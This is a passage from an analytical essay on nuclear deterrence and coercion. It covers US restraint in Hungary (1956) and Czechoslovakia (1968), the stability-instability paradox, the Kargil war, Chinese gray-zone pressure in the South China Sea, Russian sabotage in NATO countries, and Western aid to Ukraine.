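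On October 23, 1956, a student march in Budapest turned into an uprising, and Soviet troops stationed in Hungary intervened. Imre Nagy, a reform-minded communist, became prime minister. At a National Security Council meeting on October 26, Eisenhower worried that Soviet leaders might start a global war if they were losing Eastern Europe, much as Hitler had fought on when defeat was certain. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, wanted to assure the Soviets that the West would not take Hungary into NATO, and suggested making the country neutral like Austria.

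Dulles adopted part of this idea in a speech in Dallas the next day. "We do not look upon these nations as potential military allies," he said, according to the State Department's *Address by the Secretary of State* (1956). On October 29 he suggested to Eisenhower that Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, point the statement out to Soviet leaders. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1956) shows that Dulles also warned against anything that would look like selling out the satellites. Bohlen delivered the message at a reception on October 30, and Eisenhower repeated the assurance on television the following night.

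A NATO official, Alberico Casardi, had recommended leaving Moscow unsure whether the allies would intervene. He argued that if they said they would not, Soviet hard-liners could claim "carte blanche to take any repressive measures they want." But he also thought that threatening to intervene would make it harder for Moscow to back down.

The Soviet leadership decided on October 30 to withdraw its troops from Hungary, but reversed the decision the next morning, hours after Bohlen delivered the message. Some scholars have concluded that the message gave Moscow a green light. The timing is suggestive, but nobody mentions the message in the fragmentary notes of the Soviet meeting. Khrushchev argued that withdrawal would look weak and that the Western powers would gain Hungary as well as Egypt. Soviet leaders probably learned little from the message, since Dulles had already ruled out sending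 troops to Poland or East Germany.

Israel had invaded Egypt on October 29 under a secret plan with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. On November 1 Dulles told Eisenhower that discussing policy toward Hungary was academic, because the situation had "pretty much taken care of itself," and the National Security Council spent its meeting on the Middle East. That same day Nagy protested the arrival of new Soviet troops, withdrew Hungary from the Warsaw Pact, declared the country neutral and appealed to the United Nations.

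The United States had led the effort to bring Hungary before the Security Council, but now it slowed the debate. Dulles thought it a mockery for Britain and France to denounce Soviet conduct while bombing Egypt. On November 3 the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, cast the deciding vote against meeting again the next day. The Soviet attack on Budapest began at about four the next morning. At least 2,000 Hungarians died in the revolution and nearly 200,000 fled the country. The new government later executed Nagy. An earlier vote would probably not have saved him, because Moscow could veto any resolution, as it did on November 4.

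### Radio Free Europe and the hope of rescue

A New York firm questioned 1,007 refugees in Austria, and 965 said that Hungarians had expected Western aid. When the firm asked why, 19 percent mentioned Western broadcasts in general and another 7 percent named Radio Free Europe, a Munich station that the CIA secretly funded. Only 5 percent mentioned confidence in the United Nations.

Landa nevertheless thinks that news of UN debates misled Hungarians more than anything Radio Free Europe said. He points out that the interviewers had to sort a wide variety of answers into categories, and that by the time of the interviews everyone knew the UN had failed. An American businessman sheltering in a Budapest apartment building wrote in his diary that residents hugged and kissed him when they heard about a UN vote, and discussed how long a delegation's flight from New York would take. The diary shows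 that some Hungarians hoped for help through the UN, but not that the UN raised their hopes more than Radio Free Europe did. On November 4, the station repeated a report in the London *Observer* that pressure on America to help militarily might become irresistible if the Hungarians held out for three or four days.

The National Security Archive (2017) notes that other historians accuse Washington of cynicism and hypocrisy. The survey suggests that American encouragement was not the main cause of the uprising. Forty percent of respondents named Poland's example as the most important reason Hungarians had rebelled, and 11 percent named encouragement from the West. But the expectation of help may have kept people fighting after they had lost.

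### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Alexander Dubcek became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party in January 1968, and his government soon relaxed censorship. He feared a repeat of Hungary, so he repeatedly assured Moscow of his loyalty and said his country would stay in the Warsaw Pact, according to the CIA (2009). In May, Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official, recommended clearly warning Moscow against intervention. Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea with the words "no action" (Bischof, *No Action*).

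The administration thought openly supporting Dubcek would make things worse. On August 10 Rusk told Richard Nixon, the Republican presidential candidate, that the United States should not give the Russians a pretext. Many officials also believed the danger had eased. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Czechoslovakia to the Department of State* (1968) credits Dubcek with "staring down the Soviet threat of force" at talks with Soviet leaders.

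On the evening of August 20 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read President Johnson a message saying that Soviet troops had orders to enter Czechoslovakia at its government's request. Johnson said he would study it, then went back to discussing his planned visit to the Soviet Union, which the two governments were due to announce the next morning. At an emergency meeting two hours later, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said, "There is no military action we can take," and Vice President Hubert Humphrey said, "All you can do is snort and talk."

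Rusk called Dobrynin in that night, and the administration dropped the announcement. Two days later Johnson told his cabinet that the United States had no commitment to intervene, and that doing so would serve neither Czech nor American interests. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford pointed out that the United States had no mutual assistance pact with Czechoslovakia but did have "an understanding with West Germany." The invasion also made Washington reconsider its plans to withdraw troops from Western Europe, according to *No Action*.

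### Brezhnev's claim about Yalta

Soviet troops had seized Dubcek and several colleagues and flown them out of the country. *Nightfrost in Prague* (Mlynar, 1980), an eyewitness account, reports that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told the Czechoslovak delegation in the Kremlin on August 26 that nobody would help them. Brezhnev said he had asked Johnson whether the United States still recognized the results of the 1945 Allied conferences on postwar Europe at Yalta and Potsdam. He said a reply on August 18 had confirmed this without reservation for Czechoslovakia and Romania, but that Yugoslavia "would have to be discussed."

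No known American document confirms this exchange. It does not appear in the State Department records published for August 4 to 23, though these are only a selection. They show Rusk and Clifford expressing surprise at the invasion, which would be odd if Washington had just approved it. The date is also a problem, because the Soviet leadership had decided on August 17 to invade. The two governments were exchanging messages about the planned summit at about that time, and Brezhnev may have misrepresented one of them. He also had a reason to invent the reply, since he wanted his listeners to give up hope and sign an agreement.

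Even a real reply would have been ambiguous, because the Yalta agreement had promised free elections in the countries the Allies liberated. At the time, a State Department spokesman denied any agreement on spheres of influence. The Indian journalist Girilal Jain accepted that this might be technically true but argued that Washington had informally recognized the Soviet sphere (Jain, in *Russo-American Relations. Czechoslovakia No More Than a Distraction*). Jain's view fits the evidence better than Brezhnev's story. Moscow could see that the United States had stayed out of Hungary, so it did not need a secret promise to expect the same in Czechoslovakia.

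### Why the United States stayed out

The Soviet Union had far stronger local forces than the West. On November 3, 1956, a Hungarian source told American attachés that 10 to 12 Soviet divisions were in the country. Western troops could have reached Hungary by land only through neutral Austria or communist Yugoslavia. Czechoslovakia bordered West Germany, but Wheeler estimated that the Warsaw Pact had gathered 190,000 to 250,000 men for the invasion, and much of the American army was in Vietnam. Yet West Berlin was even harder to defend, and the United States risked war over it in 1958 and 1961, so local weakness can't fully explain why it didn't intervene in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

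Fear of nuclear war was real, but it does not explain the difference between Hungary and Berlin either. In 1956 the United States had several thousand nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had a few hundred. American intelligence judged on October 30 that Soviet leaders probably expected unacceptable damage in a nuclear exchange, even if they struck first. Robert Amory, a senior CIA official, proposed an ultimatum and nuclear strikes on railways and mountain passes leading into Hungary. The United States did not act on the proposal. Amory later admitted that it must look like lunacy, but said he had thought the United States would never again have such an advantage. By 1961 the Soviet Union could do more harm to American cities, but Kennedy still accepted some risk of war over Berlin.

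Despite its nuclear advantage, the United States expected heavy losses in a nuclear war. In January 1956 Eisenhower noted in his diary an official estimate that a Soviet attack would leave about 65 percent of Americans in need of medical care. The earlier condition for when a protector will fight shows why the advantage was not enough. Suppose Washington valued Hungary's independence at 5 points, and its advantage cut its losses in a nuclear war from 1,000 points to 500. The highest risk of nuclear war it would accept would rise from 0.5 percent to 1 percent. If driving out the Soviet army carried a 20 percent risk, those losses would have to fall to 25 points before intervention made sense.

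Low stakes explain the contrast with Berlin better. Losing West Berlin would have put the defense of Western Europe in doubt, while losing Hungary left Europe divided much as it had been since the late 1940s. Also, in Berlin the United States had to deter Moscow from forcing out troops already there, but in Hungary it would have had to compel the Soviet army to leave. Frommer quotes a New York Times report that the Johnson administration thought neither superpower could cross the line dividing Europe without risking a world war.

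Other priorities affected the American response but probably did not decide it. The Suez crisis explains Lodge's delays at the UN, but Dulles had ruled out sending troops to Eastern Europe eight days before Israel attacked Egypt. In 1968 Johnson seemed more interested in his summit than in the Czechs, according to History News Network's *LBJ, Nixon, & Czechoslovakia*. But Rusk had already refused in May to warn Moscow, long before the two sides agreed on a visit. Without Suez or the summit, Washington might have protested sooner and more loudly, but it probably still would not have fought.

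Washington did not treat all of communist Europe alike. After Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948, the United States gave the country economic and military aid but did not promise by treaty to defend it. Moscow did not invade. American aid may have been part of the reason, but Yugoslavia also had a large army and mountains to fight in, and it is not clear that Stalin ever decided to attack.

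### What the Soviet Union achieved by force

In Hungary the Soviet army defeated most of the resistance within days and installed a government under Janos Kadar. Czechoslovakia took longer to control, although Prague radio told people not to resist and almost no one took up arms. Soviet officials had expected local allies to form a new government, but the plan failed when most of the country refused to cooperate, and the officials then had to negotiate with the leaders their troops had arrested.

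Mlynar says that the first Soviet draft of the agreement justified the invasion and did not commit the troops to leave. The Czechoslovaks got the justification removed and obtained a promise that the troops would withdraw, conditional on the country's "normalization". Only one of them, Frantisek Kriegel, refused to sign. Civil resistance kept Dubcek in office for another eight months, until April 1969, but did not save his reforms. The last Soviet troops left in 1991.

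Both countries were easier to subdue than an independent state outside the Soviet bloc would have been. Moscow already had troops in Hungary, and each country had a ruling party and security police with long ties to the Soviet Union. Some officials were willing to govern on Soviet terms. An invader without such allies would have to find or create them, as Russia tried to do in Ukraine in 2022.

A country in a conceded sphere can sometimes avoid invasion. In October 1956 Soviet divisions advanced toward Warsaw, but they turned back after Gomulka promised that Poland would stay a loyal ally and Khrushchev came to fear that Poles would fight. In 1968 Romania denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia and mobilized its army, but it stayed in the Warsaw Pact, and the Soviet Union did not invade. The Soviets did invade Hungary, which fought but had left the alliance, and Czechoslovakia, which promised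 loyalty but did not prepare to fight. These few cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a state the dominant power's rivals will not defend is safer if it can make an invasion harder and less necessary.

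## Pressure and limited war below the nuclear threshold

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought an open war against each other, but they fought in or supplied many smaller ones, from Korea to Angola. In a 1965 essay, Glenn Snyder explained how nuclear weapons might have made this possible. If each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither could sensibly answer a limited conventional attack with a nuclear one, so limited attacks became safer to start. According to this argument, known as the stability–instability paradox, a more stable nuclear balance makes smaller wars more likely. But Snyder also saw that a small war might escalate step by step into a nuclear one, and that fear of this could also deter small attacks.

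The political scientist Robert Jervis restated the paradox in two books, *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He accepted its logic but thought its practical effect was limited, because no government can be sure of keeping a war small. If leaders believe that any fight with a nuclear power might escalate out of control, a stable balance gives them much less freedom to start one than the paradox suggests.

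### Confidence and fear

A government might start a limited war because it is confident that the war will stay limited, or because it expects fear of escalation to restrain its opponent. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, points out that scholars had used the term "stability-instability paradox" for both ideas, although the two imply opposite predictions about what happens when nuclear war becomes less likely.

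Confidence that a war will stay conventional helps the side with the stronger army, because the weaker side would lose a long conventional war and needs its opponent to fear that the war could turn nuclear. The Soviet Union could hope to win a conventional war in Europe, so NATO stationed troops and nuclear weapons near the front partly to make it less likely that a war would stay conventional. A protector that has fallen behind an AI leader in conventional weapons would have the same reason to maintain the risk of escalation.

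Leaders' control over escalation also varies from crisis to crisis. Bell and Macdonald (2019) sort nuclear crises by how controllable escalation is and how much each side would gain by using nuclear weapons first. They argue that no single model of a nuclear crisis is correct, so evidence from one crisis may be a poor guide to the next.

### Powell's model of power and risk

Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds military power to the older theory of brinkmanship, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war wins and the size of the armies hardly matters. In Powell's version, a challenger chooses how much force to use. More force gives it a better chance of winning if the fighting stays conventional, but also raises the risk that the fighting turns nuclear. A challenger that expects a very determined defender therefore uses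 less force.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between the chance of success and the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a challenger values a territory at 100 points and a nuclear war at −1,000. A small force has a 40 percent chance of taking the territory and a large force has an 80 percent chance. If the nuclear risk is 0.5 percent with the small force and 2 percent with the large one, the small attack has an expected value of 40 − 5 = 35 points and the large one 80 − 20 = 60, so the challenger uses the large force. If the risks are 1 percent and 10 percent, the expected values are 30 and −20, so it uses the small force. If even the small force carried a 5 percent risk, the challenger would do better not to attack.

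Powell finds that a less stable nuclear balance makes large conflicts less likely and small ones more likely, which sounds like the reverse of Snyder's claim. Much of the difference comes from what each means by a lower level of violence. Snyder compared conventional war with nuclear war, while Powell compares larger and smaller conventional conflicts.

The balance of conventional power can therefore matter even between two states with secure nuclear arsenals. If better drones and targeting raised the small force's chance of success from 40 percent to 80 percent without adding to the 1 percent risk, the small attack would be worth 70 points instead of 30. *Threading the Needle* (2025) similarly argues that a limited conventional threat against a nuclear-armed state can work only if the challenger has an option that would succeed militarily while staying below the level of escalation it wants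 to avoid.

An AI lead could also reduce the nuclear risk by shortening the war. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, assumes that evenly matched armies fight longer, which leaves more time for accidents and misjudgments. In his model, the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α / (p(1 − p))),

where p is the defender's chance of winning, n is the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, and α sets how quickly wars end conventionally. If n is 0.1 and α is 1, an even fight has a 2.4 percent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. A fight in which the defender has only a 5 percent chance of winning has a 0.5 percent chance.

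Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed Hungary so quickly in 1956, which Powell's emphasis on restraint does not explain. The case supports him only weakly, because Dulles had already indicated that American troops would stay out. Schram also leaves for later work whether a heavier opening strike is more dangerous in itself. But if he is right that shorter wars carry less risk, a state leading in AI that could overrun an ally in days would leave the ally's protector with much less risk to threaten.

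### The Kargil war

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Early the next year, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and seized mountain positions near Kargil, along a front of about 150 kilometers, from which they threatened the supply lines of Indian troops farther north. Pakistan claimed that the soldiers were Kashmiri militants. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* describes how India raised its strength in the area from fewer than ten infantry battalions to more than 50 and used its air force, but kept the aircraft on its own side of the line. More than 1,000 people died in battle. Pakistan withdrew in July under an arrangement brokered by President Clinton.

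Kapur argues that the war India and Pakistan fought less than a year after their nuclear tests does not fit the paradox, though it seems to, because Pakistan was the weaker side. India had about twice as many soldiers and combat aircraft. If both governments had thought nuclear war very unlikely, India could have responded by invading Pakistan, as it did in 1965 after an earlier Pakistani attack in Kashmir. Kapur argues that Pakistan could risk attacking only because India feared that a full-scale war might turn nuclear.

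Pakistani leaders told him much the same. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, said top army officers had been convinced that India "could not resort to conventional war" in response to Pakistan's support for militants in Kashmir, because Pakistan had a nuclear deterrent. A senior diplomat said the possibility of a conflict getting out of control had deterred India. Both spoke in 2004, when officials had reason to make a failed gamble look well considered. India's decision not to widen the war is better evidence, though India also had diplomatic reasons for restraint.

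Kapur's own account still depends on some stability, because Pakistan had to believe that seizing a few mountains would not bring an immediate nuclear strike. Confidence about the first stage of the war and fear of a later stage both contributed, and the case does not show that either would have been enough alone.

In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *India, Pakistan, and the Bomb*, the political scientist Šumit Ganguly argues against Kapur that nuclear weapons have kept Indo-Pakistani disputes from becoming full-scale wars. Both could be right, since the fear of nuclear war that encouraged Pakistan to cross the Line of Control may also have kept India from invading. Pakistan gained little from the incursion, however. It lost hundreds of soldiers and all the ground it had taken, and other governments gave it almost no support.

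India later became less cautious. Kapur reports that after Kargil many Indian officials came to see Pakistan's nuclear warnings as bluff. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan, and in May 2025 India struck sites across Pakistan during four days of fighting. Neither clash turned nuclear. A weaker state that relies on its opponent's fear of nuclear war may find that this fear fades each time a clash stays conventional.

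### What the statistics show

In 2009, Robert Rauchhaus found that pairs of nuclear states were far less likely than other pairs to fight a war but more likely to have lesser military disputes, which seemed to confirm the paradox. Bell and Miller reanalyzed the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), using methods they considered more suitable. They found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict.

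Earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted results* (Bell and Miller 2013) traces this exaggeration to a computational error. But its finding does not show that nuclear weapons make no difference, because there have been so few nuclear pairs. Suppose an ordinary pair of rivals fights once in 200 years, and the data contain 400 years of nuclear rivalry. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, a researcher would find one war or none about 40 percent of the time. A dataset that small can suggest a false effect, and it can just as easily miss a real one.

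Other studies have found support for the paradox using different measures. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) found that several measures of stability in the balance between nuclear states were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) counted indirect conflicts, which earlier datasets had overlooked, and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to have them. The support is therefore strongest where a nuclear state avoids fighting its rival directly.

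Bell and Miller's result for pairs with only one nuclear state is more relevant to non-nuclear states. Such pairs had more low-level conflict but not more wars. Bell and Miller attribute this to nuclear states taking on wider interests after they get the bomb, and doubt that these states use the weapons as a shield to attack conventionally stronger powers. An AI lead might widen a state's interests in the same way.

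### How gray-zone pressure works

Gray-zone pressure is coercion kept below the level that would clearly trigger a defense commitment. NDU Press (2021), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes such strategies as deliberately ambiguous and aimed at achieving a larger effect gradually while avoiding war. Schelling earlier compared the method to the way a child tests an order not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single movement seems to break the rule.

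Besides moving in small steps, a government can hide its role in an attack, for example by paying criminals to set a fire. It can also send coast guard ships or fishing boats instead of its navy, so that a defender who shoots first looks like the aggressor. *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) notes that these acts avoid crossing the relatively clear limits that international law sets on armed force, and that the risk of a larger conflict deters the victim from retaliating with force.

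A protector cannot credibly answer such acts with a nuclear threat, because too little is at stake in each one. If a protector values a reef at 0.1 points and would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war, it will accept at most a 0.01 percent risk of nuclear war to save the reef. The protector also has to tell the opponent what to stop doing. That is hard when investigators need months to establish who started a fire, or when ships come a little closer each week.

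A fait accompli can also stay below the threshold if the territory is small enough. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counts 112 faits accomplis that seized territory between 1918 and 2016, compared with 13 publicly declared threats that made a state hand territory over. In his earlier dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), he found that two-thirds of the seizures targeted a geographical gray area, meaning an island between two countries or a stretch of unclear border.

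The comparison suggests that a state wanting a small piece of land usually takes it without asking first. It does not show that seizing land works nine times as often as threatening to, because it leaves out failed attempts and concessions that governments made under private pressure. Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), he finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have persisted, and that miscalculated seizures have started many of the wars since then. Argentina's landing in the Falklands was one such miscalculation.

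### Second Thomas and Scarborough Shoals

In 1999 the Philippines ran an old landing ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground on Second Thomas Shoal, a reef that China also claims, and has kept a small garrison aboard ever since. The Philippines has a defense treaty with the United States, so the ship works as a small tripwire. China has tried to control the ship's supplies but has not tried to storm it. On June 17, 2024, Chinese coast guard personnel with knives and axes confronted a Philippine supply mission, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The Philippines did not treat this as an armed attack under the treaty, and reached a provisional arrangement with China on supplies the following month.

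The arrangement failed at least once in 2026. On September 24, Chinese ships obstructed a supply mission, apparently for the first time since 2024 (Venzon, *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission, First Since 2024*, 2026). The Philippine coast guard said the mission could not be completed, though nobody was hurt (AsiaOne, *Philippines accuses China of obstructing resupply mission in South China Sea*, 2026). When supplies got through on October 21, China announced that it had approved the delivery (Xinhua, *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao*, 2026; Ren'ai Jiao is the reef's Chinese name).

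Chinese experts quoted in Fan's *China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao* (2026) claim that every delivery to the Philippine garrison needs China's permission. Manila denied in 2024 that it had agreed even to give advance notice. If the Chinese claim became normal practice, Beijing would gain a say over the garrison's supplies without firing a shot. However, the ship and its garrison are still there after 27 years of pressure.

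China has done better at Scarborough Shoal, where the Philippines has no ship aground. It took control of the shoal in 2012 after a standoff of several weeks. On July 23, 2026, a Chinese coast guard ship fired a water cannon at a Philippine fisheries vessel there, making what a Philippine official called an indirect hit (The Straits Times' *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (2026)). The next day Chinese ships fired water cannons at two more vessels in the third confrontation of the week, while Manila was hosting Asian and Western ministers (Associated Press' *China forces fire water cannon at Philippine ships in third faceoff* (2026)). The Philippine ships had been trying to supply Filipino fishermen, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Philippines Says Ship Hit by Chinese Water Cannon at Disputed Reef* (2026).

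The pressure continued into the autumn. The Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese ship rammed a Philippine boat near another shoal in September, but China blamed the Philippines for the collision. In October Manila summoned the Chinese ambassador over remarks it considered a threat of force (MarineLink's *Chinese Coast Guard Monitors Philippine Vessel Resupplying in South China Sea* (2026)). Washington says its treaty covers armed attacks on Philippine coast guard ships in the South China Sea, but hitting a ship with a jet of water does not clearly count as one.

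### The Senkaku Islands

Japan controls the Senkakus, uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that China also claims. The United States takes no position on who owns them, but President Obama said in April 2014 that the American defense treaty with Japan covers them. Unlike the shoals, the islands therefore fall under an explicit commitment from the United States, whose nuclear guarantee also covers Japan.

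Chinese government ships began appearing much more often near the Senkaku Islands after Japan's government bought three of them from a private owner in September 2012. Japan's coast guard recorded Chinese ships in the zone just outside the islands' territorial waters on 355 days in 2024. In March 2025 Chinese ships stayed inside the territorial waters for about 92 hours, the longest intrusion until then, and in May a helicopter from a Chinese coast guard ship entered the airspace. Each step weakens Japan's claim to be the only government exercising authority there. Kuo (2021), in *Contests of Initiative*, treats such measures as part of a wider Chinese strategy in the East and South China Seas, where the United States has long been the main provider of security.

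China has not landed forces on the islands or tried to drive Japan's coast guard away with the violence it has used against Philippine boats. The American commitment may explain the difference, but so may Japan's coast guard and navy, which are much larger than those of the Philippines. A comparison of only two countries cannot separate these explanations.

### Sabotage and drones in NATO countries

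Russia's methods in Europe depend more on deniability. CSIS counted three Russian attacks there in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024, including arson and damage to infrastructure. The count includes only attacks that researchers could link to Russia, so some of the increase may come from better investigation. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at shipping centers in Germany, Britain and Poland. The Cipher Brief's *How Is War Fought in the Gray Zone* explains that Moscow uses common criminals as well as its own covert agents, and benefits when armed forces and the police share information poorly.

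On the night of September 9, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied planning to hit targets there. Ten days later, three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Poland and Estonia each asked to consult their allies, and NATO sent more aircraft and air defenses to its eastern members. In November an explosion damaged a Polish railway line used to carry aid to Ukraine, and the Polish government blamed two men working for Russian intelligence.

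NATO's nuclear weapons had no obvious role in responding to any of this. The useful responses were arrests, better air defenses and closer cooperation among police forces.

### Is gray-zone pressure a sign that deterrence works?

*The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke et al., 2024) argues that these incidents, which many officials treat as failures of deterrence, can also be signs of its success, because a challenger may send saboteurs out of fear of sending tanks. The two readings imply different behavior. If a challenger prefers gray-zone methods because they take few resources and work well, it should use them similarly whether or not the target has strong allies. If deterrence is holding it back, it should use milder methods against better-protected targets.

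Their data on 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018 mostly support the second prediction. According to their article for the website E-IR, Russia used less intense methods against NATO members and tended toward cyberattacks and election interference where the threat of a strong response was greater. Estonia, a NATO member, suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, while Georgia, which was outside NATO, suffered an open invasion in 2008. They place Ukraine between the two because Russia partly hid its role there from 2014.

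Ukraine fits this ranking badly. The war in Georgia lasted five days and killed fewer than 1,000 people, while the fighting in eastern Ukraine had killed about 14,000 by the end of 2021. Russia had also annexed Crimea. The contrast between NATO members and everyone else is much clearer. That contrast may still exaggerate the alliance's effect, since Russia may have wanted less from Estonia than from Ukraine.

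The opposing view is that small losses accumulate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Herman Kahn made an early version of this argument when he warned that even under a reliable balance of terror an aggressor could stage "an unlimited number of Munichs." In the earlier example, a protector that valued its ally at 20 points would run up to a 2 percent risk of nuclear war to save it. If the attacker takes the ally's territory in 40 slices worth half a point each, the protector will not accept a risk above 0.05 percent for any one slice, and it can lose the whole territory without reaching the point at which it would have fought.

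China's advance in the South China Sea looks somewhat like this. It occupied Mischief Reef in 1995, took control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012, and then built artificial islands with runways and missiles. None of these steps was worth a war to Washington, but together they gave China bases across a sea it had once struggled to patrol. But even many reefs together are worth far less than Manila, and an attacker that kept taking small pieces of territory would eventually reach a town or a garrison worth far more than half a point. A better reason to worry about the early losses is Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that countries that back down in one dispute are more likely to be challenged again.

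The two views can both be right about the same ally. A guarantee may deter an invasion of the Philippines without protecting a fishing ground. To protect the fishing ground, the protector and its ally need the means to respond at the same level, such as patrol ships and cameras that expose who rammed whom. They also need enough ships and equipment to keep up if the other side automates its patrols or cyberattacks.

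The model in *The Shadow of Deterrence* implies that better gray-zone defenses may lead to more peace or may provoke a challenger into war, because a state that can no longer get what it wants by limited means must either give up or use more force. Gannon and colleagues warned in a January 2022 E-IR article that Ukraine faced this risk of war. Western aid had made it better at resisting Russia's limited attacks, but it still had no firm commitment from NATO, and its army was much weaker than Russia's. Russia launched its full-scale invasion the next month.

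## Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, despite its written promise to respect Ukraine's borders. The war is the fullest recent test of what a nuclear power can force on a non-nuclear state. Russia's nuclear arsenal worked well to keep NATO's armies out, partly limited the weapons Ukraine received, and did hardly anything to frighten Ukraine into giving in.

### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

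When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes, but Kyiv used the weapons to bargain, asking for security guarantees in return for giving them up. According to Euromaidan Press (2014), the Clinton administration at first took a tough line, then offered to help Ukraine and Russia reach a settlement and became more flexible about aid for dismantling the weapons. On December 5, 1994, Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, as Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

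In the memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and not to coerce it economically. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies. They agreed to seek immediate UN Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used." All four countries agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

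The Budapest Memorandum does not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, arm it or punish an attacker. The English version calls the promises "assurances," while the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian versions use a word that normally means "guarantees," but the obligations are the same in all three.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and did not attend the consultations that Ukraine requested. The day after the 2022 invasion, it vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the attack. Britain and the United States arguably kept their promises, which were mostly about what they themselves would not do. The arrangement's main weakness was that it relied on the restraint of Russia, the country most likely to attack.

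The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia would one day threaten it. The invasion makes his argument look prescient, but Ukraine did not have a working deterrent in 1994. It would have had to take control of the warheads and learn to maintain them while Moscow and Washington tried to stop it, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine succeeded.

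### Keeping NATO forces out

On the morning of the invasion, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a special alert. NATO governments refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, which would have required their pilots to shoot down Russian aircraft. President Biden said in March 2022 that the United States would not fight a third world war in Ukraine.

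Russia's explicit threats may have added little, because Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to defend Ukraine in December 2021. But Russia's nuclear arsenal could deter the United States even without explicit threats. Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike over Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike. A conventional intervention carried the same risk because it could have escalated.

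The United States and its allies fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 and bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Unlike Russia, those countries also couldn't hit bases across Europe with conventional missiles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Russia's nuclear arsenal. Still, Western leaders spoke so often about avoiding a world war that nuclear risk was very probably a main reason they didn't fight Russia in Ukraine.

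Deterrence also restrained Russia. Most Western weapons reached Ukraine through Poland and other NATO countries, and Russia did not openly bomb the depots and airfields in those countries, though doing so would have helped its army.

### Slowing the supply of weapons

Russian officials repeatedly warned against particular kinds of aid, which Western governments eventually supplied.

| Aid | Russian warning | Western decision |
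|---|---|---|
| Western tanks | January 2023: Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's security council, says a nuclear power's defeat in a conventional war could start a nuclear war | January 2023: Germany and the United States approve Leopard 2 and Abrams tanks |
| F-16 fighters | July 2023: Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov says Russia will treat the aircraft as a nuclear threat | May 2023: Biden backs training for Ukrainian pilots; the first aircraft arrive in summer 2024 |
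| Longer-range ATACMS missiles | September 2022: the foreign ministry says supplying them would cross a red line | October 2023: Ukraine first uses a version with a range of 165 kilometers; a 300-kilometer version arrives in spring 2024 |
| Strikes deep inside Russia with Western missiles | September 2024: Putin says permission would put NATO countries at war with Russia | November 2024: Biden gives permission |

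None of these warnings stopped the aid for good, and Germany approved the tanks just six days after Medvedev spoke. But Ukraine had been asking for tanks and fighters since the first weeks of the war, and there is direct evidence that fear of escalation delayed at least one weapon. In July 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the administration was refusing to send ATACMS partly to avoid heading toward a third world war.

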